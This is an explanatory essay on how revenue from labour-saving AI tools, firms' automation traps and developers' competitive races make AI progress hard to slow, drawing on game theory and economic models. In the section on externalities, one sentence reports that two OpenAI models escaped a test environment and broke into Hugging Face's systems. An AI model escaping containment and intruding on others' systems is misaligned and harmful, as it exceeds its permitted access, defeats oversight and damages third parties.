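# Commercial incentives for deploying AI tools that reduce human toil, and why they make AI progress hard to slow

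## What toil is, and how selling relief from it could keep AI development moving

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell tools that do work their customers would otherwise pay people to do, such as writing up meetings, answering complaints and finding faults in code. Much of this work is tedious, and the people who do it are often glad to be rid of it. Some people in the industry and some of its critics think that these purchases, though individually sensible, together create serious pressure against slowing AI development, even when the developers themselves would like to slow down. In their view, current and expected revenue pays for the training of more capable models, while competition makes it expensive for any one developer to stop.

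Few companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Deployment means putting a model or tool into use, and it involves many more people because it includes both the developer's decision to release a product and an employer's decision to adopt it.

### What counts as toil

The technical use of the word "toil" comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running. In Google's *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter of their handbook, toil means work tied to running a service that tends to have these marks:

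- It is manual. Someone's hands-on time goes into it, even if only to start a script.
- It is repetitive. A task that someone does for the first or second time does not count.
- A machine could do it as well as a person, or a better design would remove the need for it.
- It arrives as an interruption, and people react to it.
- It has no enduring value: the service is in the same state afterwards.
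- It grows in step with the service, so that twice the users bring twice the work.

A task need not have all six, but the more it has, the more likely it is to be toil. Eric Harvieux (2020), a Google engineer, gives the examples of handling quota requests and copying commands from a playbook.

Dislike is not one of the criteria for toil. Google acknowledges that some people find predictable, repetitive tasks calming, and plenty of disagreeable work is not toil. Team meetings and personnel paperwork count as overhead. Clearing out a service's whole tangled set of alerts is "grungy" work, but it isn't toil because it leaves a lasting improvement. A task that needs human judgement usually isn't toil either, with one exception. If a badly designed service sends its engineers several alerts a day that each need a complicated response, answering them is toil until somebody redesigns the service,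 even though it takes judgement.

Outside software, toil is manual, repetitive work that a machine could take over and that the people doing it would gladly give up. The last condition is added to the software definition because the appeal of AI tools depends partly on people's willingness to give up the work.

A doctor who sees twenty patients writes twenty notes. Typing them is toil because it is manual, repetitive and proportional to the number of patients. The notes themselves have enduring value because the next doctor will rely on them, and deciding what the symptoms mean takes judgement. A tool that drafts a note from a recording of the visit can remove much of the typing, but the doctor still has to check the assessment.

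A customer-support queue is a clearer case. Most people who write in have lost a password or want to know where a parcel is. Their requests interrupt agents, get the same answers as the hundred before them, and leave the service unchanged. But occasionally a customer reports a double charge that nobody can explain, and an agent who traces the cause and gets it fixed has made a lasting improvement.

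Toil is thus usually only part of a job. Google aims to keep it below half of each engineer's time, and the average in its quarterly surveys is about a third, though some engineers report none and others 80 per cent. Removing all the toil from an average engineer's job would still leave two-thirds of the work. But if six people each spend a third of their time on toil, a tool that removed it would let four people do the rest of the work. The employer could then use the freed time to improve the service, which is Google's stated aim, or reduce the payroll.

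In either case, the buyer gains labour-saving value, because the tool does work that would otherwise take paid human time. An employer has the same financial reason to automate a task its staff enjoy as one they dislike, so relief from toil is only the most welcome part of a larger market. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that this market will end in the automation of whole jobs. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. They see tools that assist people as a stage that will last only while machines' abilities are limited.

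### From a saved hour to the next model

The claim that this market keeps AI development moving has five links:

1. AI tools save labour.
2. Buyers therefore pay for them.
3. Revenue, and expected revenue, draws investment.
4. Investment funds more capable models.
5. A developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and capital to its rivals.

An AI tool saves no work if it only moves the work elsewhere. A doctor gains nothing if correcting a draft takes her as long as writing one would have, and the same is true of a company whose chatbot closes requests that customers then reopen by phone.

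The amount a tool saves can differ from the amount its developer earns. A real saving may bring the developer little money, either because the relief goes to the worker and never appears in the employer's accounts, or because competition pushes the tool's price down towards its cost and the buyer keeps the gain. Managers may also pay for a tool that saves nothing because they trust a forecast or fear being late. So a finding that the tools save less than their sellers promise would not stop the spending unless buyers noticed and cut their budgets.

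Investors look further ahead than buyers do. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Borrowing has grown as well. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, reports that AI-related debt issues in 2026 passed $500 billion. Investors provide this money because they expect future income, and they would provide less if they stopped expecting it. Lenders have already become choosier. Over three months, the credit-risk premium on CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 5.57 percentage points, and bond buyers began to distinguish companies with steady cash flow from those that depend on outside finance. This part of the argument would also fail if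 governments or investors would finance frontier models anyway, for military advantage, say, because weak demand for office tools would then slow development very little.

The money a developer raises makes its models more capable only if it is spent on training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Világgazdaság put the share that served paying use at 27 per cent. The remaining $6.5 billion or so went to training, research, free users and other things, so it is only an upper limit on what went into new models. Raising more money would stop improving models if developers had to spend it on serving existing customers, or if larger training budgets stopped yielding better models. The same split is also an argument for restraint, because a company that spends so much on things other than paying customers could improve its profits by slowing down, and its shareholders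 might not object.

That matters for the last link, on which the difficulty of slowing mostly depends. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical engineer's blog post, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A developer could slow down without this harm only if its customers were content with the products they already have, or if its lead were long enough to give some of it up. Its staff and investors would also have to stay. There is some evidence that staff might. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalling that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice for which it was known. But this is an employer's recollection about careful conduct in general,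 and it doesn't show whether researchers would stay through a long halt while rivals carried on.

All five links are matters of degree, which people tend to overlook when arguing about them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that people treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so economic incentives seem all-powerful and any finite disincentive seems negligible. If any link partly failed, the pressure would weaken but not disappear.

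Each part of this argument calls for different evidence. Experiments that give a tool to some workers and withhold it from others can measure the labour saved on particular tasks. Workplace records and surveys show whether the saving persists in a real organisation and whether employers keep paying for the tool, and sales practice helps to explain why they might pay even without a saving. Economic models of firms that buy automation show when a purchase that benefits one firm leaves firms or workers worse off as a group. Company accounts and prospectuses are the best sources on investment and how it is used. The penalty for stopping alone is the hardest part to observe, because accounts don't record the business a company would have lost if it had paused. The nearest substitutes are models of developers racing one another, the slowdowns of 2026 and the history of other technologies.

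### Slower adoption, slower release, slower development

Slowing AI can mean that employers adopt the tools more slowly, that developers start selling models later, or that developers take longer to build more capable ones. An example from a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, helps distinguish these. A new version of a language model is an invention. Someone must then build it into a tool for legal research, and law firms must decide to use that tool. The model can exist for years before the firms change how they work.

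Development can therefore stay fast while adoption is slow, as long as investors pay for expected revenue. Adoption can also grow while capability development slows. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz expects that AI would sell more and be used more widely if developers moved some of their resources from raw capability to safety work.

The release of AI models can slow while their development continues. In the summer of 2026, export controls took Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and US government concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such restrictions keep a model from customers, but they do not in themselves prevent the developer from training its successor or using the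 withheld model in its own research.

Anthropic provided an opposite example later that year when it delayed pretraining its next model, the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet, as Tech Trenches points out, the company still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and nobody outside could check either the original starting date or the new one. Smaller research projects also continued, and according to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time. A training delay affects customers only if the resulting model comes out late.

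A hospital's reluctance to buy a note-taking tool is therefore poor evidence that frontier development is easy to restrain, and a postponed product launch is not much better evidence. Grace writes about slowing development itself, which could mean progressing more slowly overall, moving effort from riskier work to other work, or halting some categories of system until there is good reason to think they are safe.

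### Costs to others, and two kinds of trap

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A hospital considering a note-taking tool weighs its price against the hours it would save doctors. The hospital has no reason to consider that its fee adds slightly to the budget for the next frontier model, or that the model might endanger other people. Developers can also harm outsiders more directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which had to detect and contain the intrusion itself. Some externalities are benefits, as when one developer publishes safety research and its rivals use it.

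Rivalry adds a second difficulty. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard patterns for it. Suppose a village has two bakers who would both like Sundays off, but if only one opens, that baker takes the other's business.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two bakers does better by opening on Sunday, whatever the other does. So both open, neither wins any trade from the other, and both lose the day off they would have preferred. Promising to close would do little good, since each baker would profit by breaking her promise. A by-law with a fine for Sunday opening would work, because it would make opening less worthwhile.

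In an assurance game, each baker prefers a day off to taking a closed rival's customers, but would rather open than lose her own customers to an open rival. She will close if she is confident that the other will too. The village can then keep both bakeries closed without a fine, as long as each baker can see that the other is closed.

Press coverage typically treats AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, for example, says that AI may be safer if all developers slow together, but that any developer who slows alone risks defeat. Grace argues that the race is instead an assurance game if building a system endangers the builder enough, because each side may then do best to match the other. In practice, the remedies for the two games overlap. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the companies want government-backed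 guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at the same time. Verification would assure each company that the others were slowing, and a binding rule would address the temptation to cheat.

### Four views of the pressure

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that "unavoidable economic incentives" will bring full automation whatever anyone prefers, though they allow that delay and regulation may be possible. They have a stake in the matter because their company, Mechanize, develops training data and simulated workplaces meant to enable the full automation of the economy, according to the launch announcement reproduced in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*.

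"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone and suggests that common rules could relieve it. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing together, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow yet.

Grace thinks restraint is more feasible than either group suggests. She guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

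In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that demand will grow quickly. They expect large economic effects to take decades, because methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales. Developers could still race each other in the meantime, as long as investors are willing to wait or do not believe the forecast.

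## Economic models of firms that buy automation

If a firm pays a worker w to do a task and an AI tool would cost c, automating the task saves s = w − c, which is the task's labour-saving value. The firm also has to fit the tool into its work. This gets harder as the firm automates more tasks, because a sensible manager automates easy tasks, such as password resets, before harder ones, such as disputed bills.

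In an example where a year's wage is the unit, so that w = 1, and the tool costs 0.3, each automated task saves 0.7 before the cost of fitting it in. That cost is k times the share of tasks already automated, with k = 1, so it rises from almost nothing for the first task to 0.5 at the halfway point. The firm stops at 70 per cent, where fitting in the next task would cost as much as it saves. With 100 positions, the firm is better off by 24.5 wages a year.

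A firm has more reason to buy automation once a rival has bought it, because the rival can then cut its prices. Suppose two firms sell the same service for 1.10, and each unit costs 1 to produce. If one firm automates 70 per cent of its tasks and its average cost falls to about 0.76, it can cut its price to 0.95 and still earn more per sale than before. The other firm, which would otherwise only have missed a gain, must now either match that price and lose 0.05 on every sale, or lose its customers. If both firms automate, they may keep undercutting each other until customers get most of the saving.

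### How firms can automate more than suits them

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper by Hemenway Falk (University of Pennsylvania) and Tsoukalas (Boston University), describes a different pressure to automate that exists even without a price war. It builds on the task model of automation, in which production consists of many tasks and a firm assigns each one to a worker or a machine, and adds that workers are also customers.

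In their model, N identical firms make up a sector. All of them sell the same quantity at one market price, so each firm takes 1/N of whatever customers spend. When a firm automates a task, a worker loses the wage w. New work or benefits replace a fraction η (eta) of it. Of every unit of income they do not replace, the worker would have spent a fraction λ (lambda) on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore removes this much from the sector's sales:

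ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firm that automated the task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. The rest is an externality that falls on its rivals. Tsoukalas calls each firm's share of the loss "a tiny pinch" in a statement in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*

A firm deciding about one more task thus weighs the saving s against its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N, and the cost of fitting the task in. It stops when it has automated the share (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms chose together, they would count the whole of ℓ, because whatever one of them lost through another's layoffs would still be a loss to the group. They would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two is

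ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

as long as both shares lie between 0 and 100 per cent.

Suppose the sector has five firms that can buy the tool priced above. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products (λ = 0.5) and recover 30 per cent of their lost wages (η = 0.3). Then ℓ is 0.35, and each firm's share of it is 0.07. Every firm automates 63 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for them jointly. Compared with no automation, each firm gains about 0.022 of a wage per position, but would gain 0.061 if they all automated 35 per cent.

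The table shows the same calculations for a firm with 100 positions. Each entry is the change in the firm's yearly profit, measured in wages, relative to its profit in a sector that has not automated.

| | Other four firms automate 35% | Other four firms automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| This firm automates 63% | +10.0 | +2.2 |

The firm earns more by automating 63 per cent, whatever the others do. A firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if nobody had ever bought the tool. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm can see exactly what the layoffs will do to sales, so a lack of foresight doesn't explain the result. Knowing the rivals' plans wouldn't change the firm's best choice either, because their layoffs lower its revenue by the same amount whatever it does.

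Owners and workers both lose from the extra automation, but workers lose more. For every 100 positions, when the firms raise automation from 35 to 63 per cent, owners lose profit equal to 3.9 wages and workers lose income equal to 19.6 wages. The owners' loss is more surprising, since the usual complaint is that owners gain from automation at workers' expense. It means even someone who cared only about profits would want the firms to automate less.

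Restricted to those two choices, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If fitting the tool in costs nothing (k = 0), the choice is starker, because each further task brings the same gain or loss as the one before it and the firm automates everything or nothing. The strict prisoner's dilemma, with full automation on one side and none on the other, then requires

ℓ/N < s < ℓ

For a strict dilemma, the saving must exceed one firm's share of the lost sales, or no firm would automate. It must also be less than the total lost sales, or the firms would be right to automate everything. The five firms above do not meet the second condition, since s is 0.7 and ℓ is only 0.35. Without fitting costs, they would replace all their workers and their owners would be better off, although the former workers would have lost 70 per cent of their income. At these values of λ and η, the strict dilemma arises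 only if the tool costs more than 65 per cent of a wage. The dilemma therefore applies to a tool that is easy to install and only modestly cheaper than a person.

### Crowded markets and better tools

Competition widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. In the example, the gap is 17.5 percentage points with two firms and 28 with five. With a very large number it approaches 35, at which point firms automate twice as much as the joint optimum. A monopolist has no gap because it bears all the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries that use very capable AI, such as customer support, rather than among the dominant technology companies. They warn that the doubling depends on fitting costs being high enough (k > s). When these costs are lower, firms in a crowded market automate everything,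 and the gap shrinks as the joint optimum also approaches 100 per cent.

Tsoukalas also says in his statement that the pull towards automation strengthens as AI becomes cheaper and more capable. In the model, however, price and capability have different effects. If the tool's cost fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of tasks that firms automate would rise from 63 to 83 per cent, but the joint optimum would also rise by 20 points, to 55 per cent, so the gap between them would not widen.

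The gap between how much firms automate and their joint optimum widens if an automated task yields more output than a human one. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of customers' spending, which gives it an extra reason to automate. Because every firm does this, their shares end up unchanged. If AI produced 10 per cent more per task, and a unit of output sold for 1.10 before anyone automated, the five firms would automate about 69 per cent of tasks, while the joint optimum would stay at 35 per cent.

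The joint optimum does not change because it is measured in money, not goods. More output at a given level of spending lowers prices, which benefits anyone still earning. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates this gain and that they have not shown better AI to be harmful on balance. The same reservation applies to the simple version of the model. There, firms keep producing the same quantity, and when customers have less to spend, the price drops until everything sells. Part of what the firms lose therefore goes to buyers through lower prices.

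### Which policies work in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go through six policies and find that only a tax on automation closes the gap. For the five firms above, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Jointly best share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 66% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
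| Workers receive half of all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Agreement among three of the five firms | 49% (members), 63% (others) | 35% |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate, because everyone receives it whether or not they have lost a job. It raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, so automating the next task is as worthwhile as before. A profits tax doesn't change the incentive either, since a firm that keeps 80 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Both policies could still help people who lose their jobs.

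Retraining makes layoffs less damaging to sales, which raises the jointly best share of automation and narrows the gap. It does not slow adoption, because firms automate slightly more than before. If displaced workers recovered all their income, the gap would disappear and firms would automate 70 per cent.

An agreement among some of the firms helps its members, but outsiders gain the most. In the three-firm agreement, each member with 100 positions would earn 3.2 wages more than in a sector without automation, compared with 2.2 more if there were no agreement. Each outsider would earn 5.1 more. A member could also earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rivals would struggle to catch it, because how a firm divides its work between people and software is an internal matter. Rivals also couldn't undo the automation by retaliating. This argument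 is more convincing for thousands of small firms than for five large ones that know each other well.

The tax works because it charges each firm for the harm its automation does to rivals. A firm already bears ℓ/N of the lost sales for each task it automates, so the right tax per task is the remainder, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.28 of a wage in the example. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others. The tax office would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated, but automated tasks are hard to define and even harder to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would allow a rough estimate, and that even a rough tax would help. They also warn that a country acting alone might drive the automation abroad.

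Firms would probably fight the tax, even though the automation it would prevent hurts them. At 35 per cent automation, a firm with 100 positions would pay 9.8 workers' wages in tax each year and end up worse off than with no tax. It would come out ahead only if it got back at least 60 per cent of the money, assuming the rest left the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. That would lower ℓ, and so the tax needed, but firms would have to wait for the benefit.

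*marx keynes and ai*, from the left-wing political newsletter Unpopular Front, considers the tax too timid. It accepts the mechanism, which it traces to Marx's idea that competition coerces firms, but asks for social control over how fast firms automate and how much capacity they build. It also draws on the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often make huge investments because they fear their competitors will invest first. Such firms might slow down if they could see their rivals holding back, but the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* would not. An agreement among firms would therefore more easily solve the problem Crotty describes.

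If all of the five firms' spending on the tool went to developers, developers would receive 18.9 wages a year per 100 positions, compared with 10.5 if the firms did what was best for them as a group. The trap could therefore raise developers' revenue by 80 per cent, which strengthens the second link in the argument about commercial pressure. But the model includes only the firms that buy AI. It takes the tool's price and abilities as given and leaves out developers' fundraising, their training of new models and their fear of rivals, so it does not show that frontier development cannot be slowed. Firms could fall into the trap with tools already on sale, even if every developer stopped training. An automation tax would reduce developers' sales but would not prevent them from training new models.

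### Wages, owners' spending and the size of the sector

The basic model holds wages fixed, but in practice they tend to fall when many people are looking for work, which makes automation less attractive. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 44 per cent of their tasks instead of 63. That would still be twice the joint optimum at that wage, 22 per cent, because each firm would bear only a fifth of the lost sales it caused. The gap disappears only as wages approach the cost of the tool, which would be a poor outcome for workers.

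A more doubtful assumption is that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend it by arguing that rich people's extra money goes to luxuries or savings. When they relax it, the gap narrows. If owners spent half their profits on the sector's products, the five firms would behave as if there were three of them and automate 58 per cent.

Savings may also return to the economy as investment. MacDonell, a commentator quoted by Finviz, made this argument against a gloomy scenario from the investment research firm Citrini Research. He argued that income from higher productivity has to go to someone, who will probably spend or invest it. He added that the US Federal Reserve still had room to cut interest rates if spending weakened. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond to this argument in its general form, saying that rate cuts fail when rates are already near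 zero, or when people have permanently lost income and cannot borrow to cover the loss.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy, including investment and a central bank. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save a good deal. AI increases the range of tasks that machines can do, and capital owners' share of national income rises from 40 to 43 per cent. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it automates.

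In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the result depends on the central bank. If it holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate where it was, output falls by about 7 per cent, investment does not rise, and workers are permanently worse off. If it keeps everyone in work, the same technology eventually raises output by 10 per cent, and workers consume less at first but more later. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and do not predict a slump, but the gap between the two cases shows that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out a major influence by modelling one sector without a central bank.

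Central banks have limits too. In the first years of Fornaro and Wolf's boom, automation reduces the demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the central bank must tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the bank cannot easily cut rates that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidies for employment or lower taxes on labour, which would support workers' income while holding down firms' costs.

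In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms automate everything the technology allows, and the government's task is to keep people spending while that happens. Their advice has little to do with slowing adoption, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want firms to automate less. The disagreement is over whether spending lost in one place reliably returns in another, and how quickly. Fornaro and Wolf have the better case as long as interest rates are well above zero.

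The size of the sector also matters. Workers in the example spend half their income on the products of five firms, which is true of hardly any real industry. If they spent 2 per cent, the joint optimum would be almost 69 per cent and the firms would choose just under 70, so they would gain very little from an agreement to protect their own sales. The loss becomes serious only when the sector includes most of what people buy, and then most of the country's employers would have to agree. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a one-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry hurt sales in every other. That is right about the total loss, but it also means that no single industry has much reason to restrain itself.

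### New tasks and so-so automation

People who lose one kind of work may find another, including kinds that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) make this central to the task model in *Automation and New Tasks*. In this model, automation takes tasks from workers, which always reduces labour's share of income and can reduce the demand for workers even as productivity rises. Cheaper production may make the economy grow and create more of the work that machines have not taken over. Firms also invent new tasks at which people have the advantage, which always raises the demand for labour and its share of income.

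*The AI Layoff Trap* models new tasks only through η, the proportion of lost income that workers recover. The gap closes when η reaches 1. If η is above 1, displaced workers move to better-paid jobs and spend more than before. Competing firms then automate too little, because each gets only a fraction of the extra sales, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think most economies are below 1, citing research showing that people who lose their jobs suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. This evidence doesn't quite settle the matter. Sales depend on the income of all workers, and a new task can raise the pay of someone who was never laid off. A dismissed support agent might earn less for the rest of her life while total wages went up.

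The historical record partly supports both sides. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied US industries and attributed slow employment growth in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to weaker creation of new tasks. Productivity also grew more slowly. New work still appeared, but it made up for less of the lost work than in earlier decades.

When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas revised their paper in June 2026, AI had not displaced workers on the scale that the trap requires. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for about 55,000. The two academics say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a crisis. If the trap did take hold, they would expect mass layoffs and falling profits at the same time, which simple cost-cutting would not easily explain. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute,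 a Washington think tank, doubts this will happen. He sees little sign, in the data or even in bullish forecasts, that job losses from AI will require specially designed policies.

Automation's effect on workers depends a lot on how good the tools are. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that replaces workers without making production much cheaper. When a very good machine replaces workers, it at least creates wealth that somebody can spend on other people's work, but a so-so machine provides little to make up for the lost jobs. In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to automate its California assembly plant completely, which caused delays and breakdowns. Elon Musk later admitted that it was a mistake.

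Tesla misjudged the technology, but a firm in the trap can buy a so-so tool even if it judges the technology correctly. Suppose the tool in the example cost 0.8 of a wage instead of 0.3. Each of the five firms would still automate 13 per cent of its tasks, though all would be better off if none did. For every 100 positions, each firm would lose 2.8 wages a year compared with a sector in which the tool did not exist. At a cost of 0.3, the firms automate far more than is best for them but are still better off than they would be without the tool. The trap is therefore worst for buyers when tools save little, and experiments can measure how much they save.

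## Economic models of developers racing one another

The extra revenue from employers who buy more automation than is good for them doesn't by itself give developers a reason to hurry. A company with satisfied customers could keep the profits and train its next model slowly. To explain why it might be afraid to, economists model developers as players in a game where each one's best speed depends on how fast the others go.

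The simplest version has two developers, Ash and Birch, who can each slow down or race. Each cell gives the outcome's value to Ash, then to Birch, in arbitrary units.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Ash slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ash races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch slows, Ash gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Birch races, Ash gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both developers race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

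If large customers would leave a developer that raced while a more careful one was on the market, the payoff from racing alone would fall from 4 to 2. The other payoffs would stay the same, because when both developers race, customers have no careful supplier to switch to.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Ash slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ash races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, and Ash's best choice depends on Birch. If p is the chance that Birch slows, slowing is worth 3p to Ash on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so Ash should slow if p is more than one half. If customers were less demanding and racing alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, Ash would have to be 91 per cent sure that Birch would slow. Some assurance games are therefore nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

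Whether Ash should slow down first also depends on the payoff from racing alone. Suppose Birch can see Ash slow down. If the payoff from racing alone is 4, Birch races and Ash gets nothing. If it is 2, Birch slows down too and both get 3. Ash therefore needs to know this payoff before slowing down publicly, but has no way to look it up.

### Racing to the Precipice

A developer can also move slightly faster by skipping some of its precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice.

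In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

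Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the trim also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, which matters if the team wins, as it does with probability 1/n. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

εse/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

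If µ is at least e × n, where n is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. With five teams and the same µ and e, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The teams gain nothing by cutting precautions, because they all cut them equally and each still wins with probability 1/n.

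If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. The runner-up could overtake it only by being less safe, by a margin larger than the gap in their capabilities. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the runner-up would rather lose than take that risk, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

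The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2. At this value, differences in capability can count for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
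| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity between them both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simplified race, as its title indicates.

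There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in the case where teams know no one's capability, including their own, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers who publish test scores with each new model have moved part of the way towards the case where every team's capability is known.

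### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Putting them into safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

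When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. In the newer model, they cut safety beyond that point. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would also hurt firms that stayed out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

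An example shows how that could be rational. Suppose building AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Otherwise, the firm that succeeds gains 100 and the others gain nothing. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 20 by building AGI (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100), so it would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 40.

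The example assumes that the newcomer adds no danger. If its arrival made both firms hurry and raised the chance of catastrophe above about 73 per cent, the newcomer would do better to stay out. A small latecomer can dismiss this effect more easily than a leader whose rivals are all trying to catch up.

Bueno de Mesquita concludes that developers who ask for regulation while spending billions on AI may be acting out of self-interest rather than public spirit, because shared limits would relieve some of the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. This self-interest also makes their requests easier to believe.

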